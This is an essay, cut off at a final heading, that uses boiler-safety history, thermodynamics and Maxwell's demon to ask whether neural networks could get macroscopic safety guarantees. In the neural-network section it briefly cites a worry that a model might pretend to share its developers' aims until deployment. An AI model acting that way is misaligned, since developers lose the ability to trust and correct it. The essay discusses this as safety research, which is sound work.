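# Can AI safety be guaranteed the way engines and bridges are? Macroscopic laws, tested properties and their limits

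## What it means to guarantee behaviour without knowing the small-scale details

In engineering, a guarantee is a claim that, under stated conditions, a stated behaviour will not occur or will occur with at most a stated probability. Engineers can guarantee the behaviour of boilers, bridges and aircraft without tracking individual atoms. They use macroscopic laws, which relate a few measurable bulk quantities, such as pressure, temperature or load, and hold whatever the small-scale details are. Modern artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can yet fully explain, and some researchers hope to find similar laws for them. Writers on software and writers on AI have both cited the early steam engine as a precedent.

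### Boilers before and after thermodynamics

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch, and they seldom exploded. From the early 1800s, Richard Trevithick and other engineers went above 30 pounds, according to the historian Bartrip in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. High-pressure engines were economical but dangerous. On Good Friday 1817, a high-pressure boiler burst on a passenger boat leaving Norwich. Eleven people died, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. The House of Commons appointed a select committee the next month. Hansard's record of that day's debate shows that members already disagreed about the cause. The member who proposed the committee blamed the cast iron in the boiler, while two others blamed an overloaded safety valve, the weighted lid that steam lifts when the pressure gets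 too high.

*An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (Partington, 1822) printed the committee's evidence and report. The boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder 8 feet long and 4 feet 2 inches across, and its builders had meant it for 40 pounds per square inch. After a fitting at one end gave way, somebody replaced that end with a cast-iron one. The committee concluded that both sides of the debate had been right, because the boiler was badly built from the wrong material and someone had also overloaded the valve.

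It recommended that boilers on passenger boats be made of wrought iron or copper, and that a skilled engineer test each one. Each boiler should have two safety valves, one out of the engine-man's reach. The valves should open at no more than a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in the test, and no more than a sixth of the pressure it was calculated to bear. Anyone who put extra weight on a valve should pay a penalty. None of this became law at the time. The bill passed its second reading on 8 July, and the House then put off further consideration for three months. Bartrip adds that the country had no official engineers to do the inspecting.

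In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on a mathematical theory of learning, Jesse Hoogland (2025) compared the present situation in AI to Norwich. AI developers might choose designs that are easier to interpret, as the committee chose wrought iron. Guardrails correspond to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities correspond to pressure tests. Hoogland said the committee also made "theoretical requests" for long-term research into the laws of gases, which were met some decades later by thermodynamics. However, the report that Partington printed contains no such request. The committee called the means of prevention "simple and easy" and gave only practical rules.

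Leveson's *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994) drew on the same history three decades earlier, when computers were starting to take control of dangerous machinery. Ten years later, her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* summarized the argument, which differs from Hoogland's. Engineers learned thermodynamics and the strength of materials quickly, she wrote, but they didn't know how pressure built up in a boiler, what corrosion did to it, or why it burst. Safety devices failed for that reason until well after the middle of the nineteenth century.

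British figures support her on the timing. Physicists had the main laws of thermodynamics by the early 1850s, yet Bartrip's table gives 209 deaths from boiler explosions in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better record-keeping and the spread of steam explain part of the rise, but deaths also grew faster than the horse-power of stationary engines. For the United States, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. The causes were mostly mundane, and a better theory of heat would have prevented few of the explosions. In 1872 the boiler inspector Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, listed 1,046 explosions and assigned a cause to 649. He attributed 145 to worn or corroded boilers, 137 to excess pressure (often from wedged or overweighted valves), 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119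 to collapsed internal tubes and 114 mainly to low water or deposits on the plates.

Leveson's claim that safety measures failed until the science caught up is too strong. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) calculated the rate of steamboat explosions per person-mile on the western rivers of the United States. The rate fell from about 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.006 in 1851, before the effective federal safety law of 1852, and to 0.002 in 1860. Much of the gain came from craftsmen who made small improvements year after year. Experiments also helped. In the 1830s a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia even blew up test boilers in a quarry. Rivermen knew that low water was associated with explosions, but not why. Wrong theories could also persist after experiments had disproved them. The Franklin team showed that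 water in a boiler does not break up into explosive gases, but Marten reports that an English jury still believed it did in 1866.

### The parts of a guarantee

A macroscopic guarantee has six parts. The table gives them for a boiler the size of the Norwich one, built and run by the committee's rules. The diameter and working pressure come from the 1817 evidence, while the plate thickness and strength are round figures for illustration.

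| Part | What it is | In the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour ruled out, and under what conditions | The shell will not burst while the steam stays at or below 40 pounds per square inch |
| Variables | A few measurable bulk quantities | Pressure p; diameter D = 50 inches; plate thickness t = 0.25 inch |
| Law | A relation between the variables | Stress in the plate: σ = pD/2t |
| Tested properties | What only measurement can supply | The plate, joints included, tears at S = 30,000 pounds per square inch |
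| Domain of validity | The conditions in which tests have shown the law and the properties to hold | A thin cylindrical wall of sound plate, at the temperatures of the tests |
| Margin | The distance kept from failure | The valve opens at a sixth of the calculated strength or a third of the test pressure, whichever is lower |

The law comes from a balance of forces. If a cylinder of length L is cut in half lengthwise, steam pushes the halves apart with a force of pDL. Two strips of metal, each with an area of tL, hold them together with a pull of σ per square inch, so 2σtL = pDL, and σ = pD/2t. The equation is the same for iron, copper or any other thin shell. At 40 pounds of steam, the plate carries a stress of 4,000 pounds per square inch. It tears when σ reaches S, which happens at a pressure of 2tS/D, or 300 pounds. One limit is a sixth of that, or 50 pounds. If the boiler has passed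 a test at 120 pounds, the other limit is 40, so the valve must open at 40, the lower of the two.

Most of the trouble comes from the limited conditions under which the equation and the test are valid. The equation covers the curved wall, but the Norwich boiler was too weak at its end. John Taylor, a witness in the evidence that Partington printed, described a boiler that passed a cold-water test at 100 pounds and normally ran at about 40. It broke one day at less than 20 because heat had expanded the cast iron unevenly, which the cold test could not reveal. Another witness, Timothy Bramah, thought the test itself could do harm, since a boiler built for 100 pounds and strained to 200 might afterwards break at 40. Even a sound boiler eventually falls outside the valid conditions as fire and rust thin its plates. Josias Jessop expected any boiler to last two or three years.

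The guarantee also depends on the valve working. William Chapman told the committee about a man who sat on a valve to get "a good start" and blew up the boiler. In an 1851 debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker complained that someone had tied down the valves of the steamboat Cricket for seven days in a row.

### Three grounds for a guarantee

Some guarantees rest on a universal law that rules out an outcome for every system. Conservation of energy rules out an engine that does more work, cycle after cycle, than the energy it takes in, and the second law of thermodynamics sets a stricter limit on the work any engine can get from heat. Because these laws apply to every engine, nobody has to test a particular one. But such laws rule out few outcomes, and neither of these two rules out a boiler bursting.

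The bursting calculation combines a balance law with a tested property. The balance of forces applies to every material, but each kind of plate has its own tearing strength, which somebody has to measure. With both, an engineer can make predictions about a boiler not yet built, as long as the boiler stays within the domain of validity.

The only evidence for a rule of practice is its record. Rivermen followed a good rule of this kind when they kept the water high in their boilers. But a record can go out of date when the machines or their numbers change. Seth Hunt, a former American official, assured the committee of 1817 that no high-pressure engine had ever had an accident in America. High-pressure engines then became standard on the western rivers. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3,270 deaths from steamboat explosions across the United States between 1816 and 1848.

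### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, multiplies and adds them, passes the results through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers. It then outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs do on a set of examples, and training is the process that lowers it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a basic form of training in which each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets how far to move.

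A network with one parameter, f(x) = θx, can be trained on one example, in which an input of 2 should give 6. The loss is (2θ − 6)². At θ = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so a step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves θ to 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.64. Training a large language model uses the same kind of step with billions of parameters or more.

A researcher can record a neural network's every parameter, every intermediate value and every step of training, which no physicist can do for the molecules in steam. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle is complexity. Anyone with the parameters can compute what the network does with a single input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of a hundred words, and a list of parameters does not summarise what the network will do across all those strings.

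Good results in training do not guarantee good behaviour in use because, as Hoogland stresses, two networks can behave identically on the training data and differently afterwards. Suppose f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. All networks with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 then give the same answers in training. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the answer is θ₁, which could be any number. Hoogland worries about the case where a model pretends to share its developers' aims until they put it to use.

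One way to tell such networks apart is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding the internal parts and algorithms that produce its behaviour. Simon and colleagues liken it to biology. They also want a theory more like physics, which would describe training and performance through coarse statistics of the whole network. One of their aims for this theory is to give AI safety work a rigorous foundation.

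### Average case and worst case

The theory that Simon and colleagues foresee mostly concerns averages, and they explicitly put accurate average-case predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. An average-case claim describes typical performance over some distribution of inputs, for instance that the mean error is below some figure ε. A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set, so the error must be below ε on each one. The difference can matter a lot for safety. If a model gives dangerous help on one request in a million, its average performance is excellent, but it will fail about a thousand times in a billion requests, and a person who has found one of the bad requests may be able to repeat it at will.

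For steam pressure, the two kinds of claim are almost the same. Pressure is an average over the impacts of roughly 10²⁶ molecules in a boiler the size of the Norwich one, and it varies by chance by only about one part in ten trillion, so an engineer can ignore the worst possible arrangement of the molecules. But averaging did not cancel out the effect of the man who sat on the safety valve.

A guarantee for an AI system would have to deal with both the system's small-scale details and the people who try to make it fail. Can anyone state a claim about how a neural network will behave, find a few measurable variables and a law that relates them, and show that the law holds, with a safety margin, on the inputs the system will actually meet, including those an opponent picks?

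## How thermodynamics limits every engine

Thermodynamics is the study of heat, work and the changes they cause in bulk matter. Its laws guarantee that no heat engine, whatever its design or material, can convert more than a certain fraction of the heat it receives into work. That limit depends only on the temperatures of the engine's heat source and of the sink where it releases waste heat.

### The two laws

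The first law is the conservation of energy. If a system takes in heat Q and work W is done on it, its internal energy U changes by ΔU = W + Q. According to Fowler's *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency*, Rudolf Clausius stated the law in 1850, after James Joule's experiments had convinced him that heat was a form of energy.

*A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1997) gives the best-known forms of the second law. Clausius's form says that no process can have as its only result that heat passes from a body to a hotter one. Kelvin's form says that no process can have as its only result that a body cools and work is done. The word "only" matters because a refrigerator does move heat from cold to hot, but it uses up work. The first law would allow a ship to run on heat drawn from the sea, but the second law rules it out.

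### Carnot's argument

In each cycle, a heat engine takes heat Qh from a hot body at temperature Th, does work W, and gives the remaining heat Qc to a cold body at temperature Tc. By the first law, W = Qh − Qc, and the engine's efficiency is W/Qh. A reversible engine can also run backwards, using work W to take Qc from the cold body and deliver Qh to the hot one. It must have no friction, and heat must flow only between parts at almost exactly the same temperature.

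In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine can beat a reversible one that works between the same two temperatures. He thought of heat as a fluid that engines never use up, so in his version a better engine would have produced work from nothing. Fowler credits Clausius with seeing that the argument was almost right and that only the conserved fluid had to go. The corrected argument runs as follows:

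1. Suppose that a reversible engine turns 50 of every 100 joules of heat into work, and that a rival engine turns 60 of every 100 into work between the same two bodies.
2. The rival takes 100 joules from the hot body, does 60 joules of work and gives 40 joules to the cold body.
3. Those 60 joules of work drive the reversible engine backwards. It takes 60 joules from the cold body and delivers 120 to the hot one.
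4. Both engines are now back in their original condition, with no work left over. The hot body has gained 20 joules and the cold body has lost 20.
5. Heat has passed from cold to hot with no other effect, which contradicts Clausius's form of the second law. The rival engine therefore cannot exist.

If both engines are reversible, the argument works in either direction, so all reversible engines between the same two temperatures have the same efficiency. The five steps use only the heat and work that pass in and out, and the fact that one engine can run backwards. They don't depend on the working substance, such as steam or air, so an engineer can reject the rival without inspecting its insides.

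Since the answer is the same for every substance, the simplest one will do to calculate it. Let n moles of an ideal gas expand at temperature Th from volume V1 to V2. The gas takes in heat nRTh ln(V2/V1), where R is a constant. Then insulate it and let it expand to V3, so that it cools to Tc. Compress it at Tc to V4, which makes it give up heat nRTc ln(V3/V4). Finally, insulate it again and compress it back to V1 and Th. In the insulated steps TV^(γ−1) stays constant, where γ is a property of the gas, and it follows that V2/V1 = V3/V4. The logarithms cancel, leaving Qc/Qh = Tc/Th, so

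efficiency = 1 − Qc/Qh = 1 − Tc/Th.

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. For a hot body at 600 K and a cold one at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%. Steam at the Norwich boiler's 40 pounds of pressure is at about 415 K. An engine that took in heat at that temperature and gave up its waste heat at 373 K, the boiling point of water in the open air, could turn at most about 10% of the heat into work.

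### Entropy as an ordering of states

Clausius and Kelvin both used words such as "heat" and "hotter", which Lieb and Yngvason thought needed a precise meaning first. In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1999), they derived the law from axioms that assume neither heat nor temperature. Their shorter guide gives the results without the proofs.

They start with states, such as a kilogram of copper with a certain energy and volume. A state Y is adiabatically accessible from a state X, written X ≺ Y, if someone can turn X into Y using machinery and a weight. The machinery must return to its original state, but the weight may end up higher or lower. The process can be violent. For example, if someone releases a piston and hydrogen bursts into a larger volume, the state it settles into is accessible from the original one. The original state is not accessible from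 the new one, because squeezing the gas back to its original volume with a falling weight leaves it with more energy than it started with.

Entropy encodes this ordering by giving each state a number S. For any two comparable states X and Y, X ≺ Y exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). Entropy doubles when the system doubles in size, and the entropy of two systems together is the sum of their entropies. Lieb and Yngvason call this additivity astonishing. It determines which joint changes are possible for two systems without our knowing how they interact. One system can lose entropy, provided the other gains at least as much.

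Entropy assigns a number to a state by comparing it with two reference states, X0 and X1, where X1 is accessible from X0 but not the reverse. The entropy of X is the largest fraction λ for which a mixture of λ parts of X1 and 1 − λ parts of X0 can turn into X. For example, X0 could be copper at 300 K and X1 copper at 1,200 K, with the heat capacity of copper treated as constant. If half a kilogram of each is put in contact, the whole kilogram ends at 750 K. If an ideal engine runs between them instead, it raises a weight and the copper ends at √(300 × 1,200) = 600 K. If more than half of the copper starts hot, no permitted process can bring it all to 600 K, so copper at 600 K has an entropy of ½ on this scale.

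Temperature can then be defined from entropy, with 1/T as the entropy a system gains per unit of energy added at fixed volume. Carnot's limit also follows. After a full cycle the engine is back in its first state, so its own entropy is unchanged. The hot body has given up heat Qh and lost entropy Qh/Th, and the cold body has received heat Qc and gained entropy Qc/Tc. Total entropy cannot fall, so Qc/Qh, the fraction of the heat that the engine discards, is at least Tc/Th.

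A neural network can learn this ordering from particles alone. Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025), in *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, simulated 500 to 2,000 gas particles in an insulated box with a moving piston. They trained a network to tell which of two very short clips of the particles came later, and it was right on about 95% of test pairs. The single number it computed for each clip behaved like an entropy. For instance, when the researchers masked part of the image in both clips to imitate a smaller system, the network still ordered them the same way 94% of the time. The gas was already known to have an entropy, so the experiment shows that a network can find a macroscopic variable where one exists, but not which other systems have one.

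### What the entropy argument assumes

In *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, the philosopher Jos Uffink counts 15 axioms in the 1999 paper. He attributes the number partly to how much the paper proves, including that entropy is additive and essentially unique. The three premises that matter most here are equilibrium, comparability and scaling.

A system in equilibrium has settled down, so a few numbers such as energy and volume describe it. Away from equilibrium there is generally no single entropy. Lieb and Yngvason (2013), in *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, define two instead. S− is the highest entropy of any equilibrium state from which someone could have made the present state, and S+ is the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state it could settle into. Their example is two equal pieces of copper, one at 300 K and the other at 1,200 K, joined by a thin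 layer that conducts heat. If the only permitted operations are rubbing the pieces and letting heat flow, S− is the entropy of the copper at 300 K throughout, and S+ is its entropy at 750 K. If someone can take the pieces apart and run an ideal engine between them, both values become the entropy at 600 K. If the pieces are stuck together, heat leaks through the layer while the engine runs, and S− and S+ still differ. The two values still put upper and lower bounds on the most work anyone can get from the copper, so there is still a guarantee, but a less precise one. Lieb and Yngvason doubt that entropy means anything for an exploding bomb, because no reproducible set of bulk measurements describes the moment after the blast.

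Comparability means that, for any two states of the same material, a process leads from at least one to the other. Without it, no single number assigned to each state could show, as entropy does, which states can be reached from which. Any two numbers can be ranked, so they would imply a process between two states even where none exists. Other theorists had taken comparability as an axiom. Lieb and Yngvason derive it for equilibrium states from simpler assumptions, including some about thermal contact, but they find it implausible for non-equilibrium states in general.

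Scaling means that half a kilogram of copper behaves like a kilogram, only smaller. The fraction λ makes sense only for systems that scale this way. Atoms do not, and neither do stars, because half a star has different gravity and so a different pressure inside. Small drops also scale imperfectly because they have more surface for their volume than large ones. In *Entropy Meters and the Entropy of Non-extensive Systems*, Lieb and Yngvason (2014) partly solve this problem by letting a scalable system act on one that does not scale and working out the entropy from the changes that are possible. Their method still requires comparability, and they expect the second law to become "fuzzy" near atomic size. A rival definition in *New definitions of thermodynamic temperature and entropy* (2019) does not need a many-particle measuring system, so it might apply to some smaller systems. A thermodynamic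 description of neural network training needs a counterpart for each of these premises.

### Rare violations in small systems

Statistical mechanics, which Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs developed in the nineteenth century, explains bulk laws by the statistics of molecules. It turned the second law from an absolute rule into a statement about probability. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given bulk state. Molecules can drift by chance into a state with fewer arrangements, but the probability falls exponentially with the size of the drop in entropy.

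*Nonequilibrium thermodynamics at the microscale* (Boksenbojm, Wynants and Jarzynski, 2010) gives an exact version of the second law for work. For a system in surroundings at a single temperature T, the ordinary second law becomes W ≥ ΔF, where F = U − TS is the free energy. The work needed to change the system is at least the rise in its free energy. In a small system, a single run may need less. The chance that it needs at least nkT less than ΔF is at most e^(−n), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

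At 300 K, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In a cycle that returns the system to its starting state, ΔF is zero, so any net work gained comes entirely from the heat of the surroundings. The chance of gaining at least 10kT in this way is at most 1 in 22,000. Lifting a 0.1-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre takes about a billionth of a joule, or 240 billion kT. The chance of gaining that much is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 100 billion, so engineers can treat it as impossible.

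The bound follows from an equation that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997:

⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ = e^(−ΔF/kT).

The angle brackets stand for an average over many runs, each of which starts in equilibrium at temperature T. The equation holds however fast or roughly the experimenter drives the system. Boksenbojm and colleagues illustrate it with a strand of RNA stretched between two tiny beads in water. A pipette holds one bead and a laser holds the other. The work differs from run to run because the water molecules sometimes help and sometimes hinder. As *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025) notes, single runs can use less work than ΔF, though the average cannot. Suppose ΔF is zero and each run either takes 2kT of work or yields kT. If a fraction p of runs take work, the equation requires pe⁻² + (1 − p)e = 1, so p is about two-thirds. About a third of the runs therefore yield work, but the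 average run still takes about kT, which is consistent with the second law.

The proof is short for a system that is isolated while the experimenter works on it. In equilibrium, a starting state with energy E has probability e^(−E/kT)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all states. The work W is the final energy E′ minus E, so multiplying the probability by e^(−W/kT) cancels E and leaves e^(−E′/kT)/Z. Under the laws of mechanics, any set of starting states evolves into a set of final states of the same volume, so summing e^(−E′/kT) over the starting states gives the same total, Z′, as summing it over the final states. The average of e^(−W/kT) is therefore Z′/Z, which equals e^(−ΔF/kT) by the statistical definition of free energy.

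The equation limits rare events as well as averages, but those rare events are hard to measure. *Fluctuation relations* (2012) warns that one more run can significantly shift an estimate of ΔF from the equation, even after an experimenter has averaged hundreds or thousands. A few runs with unusually low work can dominate the average.

The result also depends on how the runs start. Boksenbojm and colleagues point out that if every run starts with exactly the same energy, theorists can construct cycles that yield work on average. The theorem also doesn't rule out gaining work by choosing the starting states, or by watching the molecules and acting when their motion happens to be favorable, as Maxwell's imaginary demon does.

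### What the laws leave open

Engineers can use the second law of thermodynamics to rule out some engines, but not to choose a valve or the thickness of a plate. Carnot's limit, which follows from the law, caps the efficiency of an engine running between 600 K and 300 K at 50%. It also shows that letting heat cross a large temperature gap wastes work.

The law also does not determine how fast an engine delivers work. A reversible engine passes heat across vanishingly small temperature differences, so it runs infinitely slowly and produces no power. To predict a real engine's power, an engineer has to know how fast heat flows through its walls, which depends on their material. A common model assumes that the flow is proportional to the temperature difference and that the engine has no other losses. At maximum power, such an engine has an efficiency of 1 − √(Tc/Th), which is 29% for the same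 two temperatures. A different rule for heat flow would change this figure but not Carnot's 50% limit.

The second law also can't predict when an explosion will happen. Two grams of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen can turn into 18 grams of water, and a chemist can calculate from entropy that the change will not reverse by itself in an insulated vessel. But the mixture of hydrogen and oxygen is metastable, meaning it doesn't change until something pushes it over an energy barrier. It can sit at room temperature for years and then explode when a spark ignites it. To estimate when, the chemist needs measured reaction rates and some knowledge of who might ignite it.

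### Protection from microscopic detail

Carnot showed that the limit does not depend on the working substance, and many other bulk laws also hold across very different materials. In January 2000 the physicists Laughlin and Pines proposed a general reason in *The Theory of Everything*. They wrote that the equation governing everyday matter is known, but that no computer will ever solve it accurately for many more than about ten particles, because the memory needed grows exponentially with their number. Yet some experiments on large, imperfect samples give extremely exact results. For example, in a thin layer of electrons at low temperature in a strong magnetic field, a current along the layer produces a voltage across it. The ratio of current to voltage, called the Hall conductance, is unaffected by dirt in the sample and in the simplest cases is a whole-number multiple of e²/h, where e is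 the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant.

Laughlin and Pines call such a state of matter a protectorate, meaning a stable state whose low-energy behaviour depends only on an organizing principle. Their simplest example is a crystal. Any crystalline insulator carries sound waves, whatever its atoms are, because the atoms sit in a regular pattern, so a physicist learns little about the atoms from the sound. Laughlin and Pines also make the more controversial claim that nobody can deduce these principles from the microscopic equation, even in theory. In his June talk *Mesoscopic Protection*, Laughlin (2000) also called it incorrect to think that such effects follow deductively from the small-scale laws.

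A later theorem counts against the second claim. Hastings and Michalakis (2013), in *Quantization of Hall Conductance For Interacting Electrons on a Torus*, started from a microscopic description of interacting charged particles on an L-by-L grid whose opposite edges join up. They assumed that the forces have limited strength and range, that charge is conserved, and that a single lowest-energy state lies below an energy gap that does not shrink as the grid grows. They proved that the Hall conductance differs from a whole-number multiple of e²/h by an amount that falls almost exponentially with L. Hastings (2020), in *A Personal History of the Hastings-Michalakis Proof of Hall Conductance Quantization*, credits Laughlin himself with the basic physical argument, but a proof for interacting electrons had long been an open problem.

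Laughlin and Pines had argued that approximate calculations cannot predict exact results. The proof avoids this problem because it never solves the equation for any particular material. It covers every system that meets its assumptions, which supports their other claim, that the details do not matter. They could still reply that physicists found the effect by experiment and would probably not have guessed it from the equation, and that the theorem assumes an energy gap, so someone still has to show that a real material has one.

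Laughlin and Pines acknowledge that protection also has limits. When several kinds of order compete in a material, as in the copper-based superconductors, small details can determine which one forms. Explosions have no protection and differ unpredictably from one experiment to the next. Anyone who hopes that some behaviour of neural networks is protected in this sense would need to find the condition that corresponds to the energy gap, and a way to check that a given network meets it.

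## Maxwell's demon: an intelligent agent against a macroscopic law

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that can see and sort single molecules, and so seems able to break the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell thought of it in 1867 and published it in his textbook *Theory of Heat* in 1871. The second law does not describe individual molecules, and the demon exploits this by using information about them. A macroscopic guarantee for an AI system would face a similar threat from any agent that could observe and use the details the guarantee leaves out.

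### The thought experiment

Two chambers of gas at the same temperature share a wall with a tiny door. Temperature reflects an average, so each chamber holds both fast and slow molecules. The demon opens the door when a fast molecule approaches from the left or a slow one from the right, and keeps it shut otherwise. The right chamber gets hotter and the left one colder, although the demon has done no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference. A simpler demon lets molecules through in one direction only and builds up pressure on one side.

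Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, quotes Maxwell's description of a "very observant and neat-fingered being". Maxwell concluded that the second law of thermodynamics holds for people who can handle matter only in bulk, and he did not think he had refuted it.

*Information Thermodynamics* (2011) defines the demon as a feedback controller, a device that measures a system at the scale of its thermal fluctuations and acts on the result, so the demon does not need a mind. But a simple mechanical door cannot do its job. In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor with a spring so weak that a single molecule could push it open. Such a door would soon be as warm as the gas and flap at random, so molecules would pass both ways. This left open whether a device that measures and decides could do better.

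### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box with one molecule in it. His engine works as follows:

1. The molecule moves around a box of volume V, whose walls stay at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box.
3. It finds out which half holds the molecule and records the answer, which is one bit.
4. It ties a weight to the partition so that the molecule's push will raise it. The partition slides slowly to the end of the box.
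5. The demon takes the partition out, and the box is as it was at the start.

A molecule confined to a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. As v grows from V/2 to V, the molecule does work equal to the integral of (kT/v)dv, which is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. The energy enters through the walls as heat. The engine has therefore turned heat from a source at a single temperature into work, which Kelvin's form of the second law forbids.

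The engine gains work only if the demon's record is right. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) points out that if the demon ties the weight to the wrong side, the weight drives the partition against the molecule and the engine loses work.

### Where the cost falls

Szilard defended the second law by arguing that the measurement must create at least as much entropy as the engine removes. In the 1950s Léon Brillouin suggested how. Inside a box at one temperature, the demon sees only a uniform glow, so it needs a lamp to find the molecule. The lamp's light must stand out from the glow, and absorbing it creates more entropy than the demon can remove. But Brillouin had shown this only for measurements that use light.

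In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, attributed the entropy increase to a different step, one that is logically irreversible, meaning that its output does not determine its input. Resetting a bit to 0 is an example, because afterwards nobody can tell whether it was 0 or 1. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the standard argument. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and after the reset it has none. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Landauer's principle is that the reset therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

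Copying a result into a blank memory destroys no information, so in theory a demon can measure without expending energy. In 1982 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, pointed out that the demon then holds one more bit after every cycle. The cycle isn't really complete until the memory returns to its initial state, and resetting it takes at least as much work as the engine produced. A demon with plenty of blank memory can postpone the reset, but *Beyond the Carnot limit* (2025) notes that it can extract no more work once the memory is full. The same paper describes a scheme by Vaccaro and Barnett that erases the memory using the angular momentum of spinning particles instead of energy, so the quantity that has to balance is entropy.

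Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, turned this into a general bound. For a system at a single temperature, the work W that a feedback controller can extract obeys

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I,

where ΔF is the rise in the system's free energy and I is the mutual information, the amount that the measurement reveals about the system. Here I is in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For Szilard's engine ΔF is zero. A perfect reading gives I = ln 2 and allows work of 0.69kT. If the reading is wrong one time in ten, I = ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.37, and the most the demon can gain on average is 0.37kT.

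For an engine that takes heat Qh from a hot body at Th and gives up waste heat to a cold body at Tc, the bound becomes W ≤ (1 − Tc/Th)Qh + kTc·I. The first term is Carnot's limit, so a demon can exceed it, but only slightly. With the cold body at 300 K, getting one extra joule of work takes 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of perfect information, or about 44 billion gigabytes. In later papers, Sagawa and Ueda argued that measuring and erasing together require at least kT·I of work, which cancels the gain.

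### Demons in the laboratory

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built the first working engine of Szilard's type. They pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass plate so that the pair could rotate. Electric fields made the rotation resemble movement on a spiral staircase, which the beads would normally drift down. A camera checked their angle every 44 milliseconds. If the beads had reached a certain region by chance, a computer switched the field 1.1 milliseconds later so that they settled on the next step up. The beads climbed, gaining 0.062kT per cycle more than the switching put in. This gain came from 0.22 nats of information and was 28% of what the bound allows. With a longer delay, the information was out of date by the time the field switched, and the beads went down again.

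The demon was an ordinary computer, which used vastly more energy than the beads gained. Even an ideal memory would have needed more energy than they gained. The camera found the beads in the chosen region in only 5.9% of cycles, so the record was mostly "no". *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes how a demon could compress such a record, in principle without using energy, before erasing it. Compression would lower the minimum energy needed for erasure from 0.69kT to 0.22kT per cycle, which is still more than three times the gain.

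Bérut and his co-workers measured the heat given off when a bit is erased, in an experiment first reported in 2012. A laser that switched rapidly between two points held a glass bead two micrometres wide in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards the 0 side by moving the water around it, and raised the barrier again. Slower pushes gave off less heat. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72kT for very slow erasure. Landauer's predicted minimum is 0.693kT, and each data point had an uncertainty of about 0.15kT. Some single runs gave off less heat than the minimum, and a few absorbed heat, but the average stayed above it.

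Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came closer to Szilard's design. They used two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, with one extra electron that could be on either. A sensor found the electron, a quick change of voltage trapped it, and a slow return to the starting voltage let it draw heat from its surroundings. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine gained an average of 0.75kT ln 2 per cycle. Cycles in which the trap worked correctly gave about 0.9kT ln 2, but errors lowered the average. Without the sensor, half the cycles would have gone wrong and the engine would have consumed 1.55kT ln 2 per cycle on average.

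More recent engines handle many particles at once. In *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025), a camera tracks particles suspended in a liquid, and a wall moves inwards whenever the strip beside it is empty. This compresses the particles without pushing them, and they do mechanical work when they expand.

*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, February 2026) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit took only 78% of Landauer's minimum work. The bit was stored in the position of a tiny vibrating strip, left or right of centre. An electronic circuit created an energy well on each side by switching a voltage each time the strip crossed the middle, and the work fell below the minimum when the circuit switched slightly late. In their explanation, the violation is only apparent, because a circuit that switches late has to store which side the strip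 came from, and the measurement of work leaves out this information. With a very long delay, the measured work would fall to zero, but erasing the circuit's own memory would take exactly kT ln 2.

### Earman and Norton's dilemma

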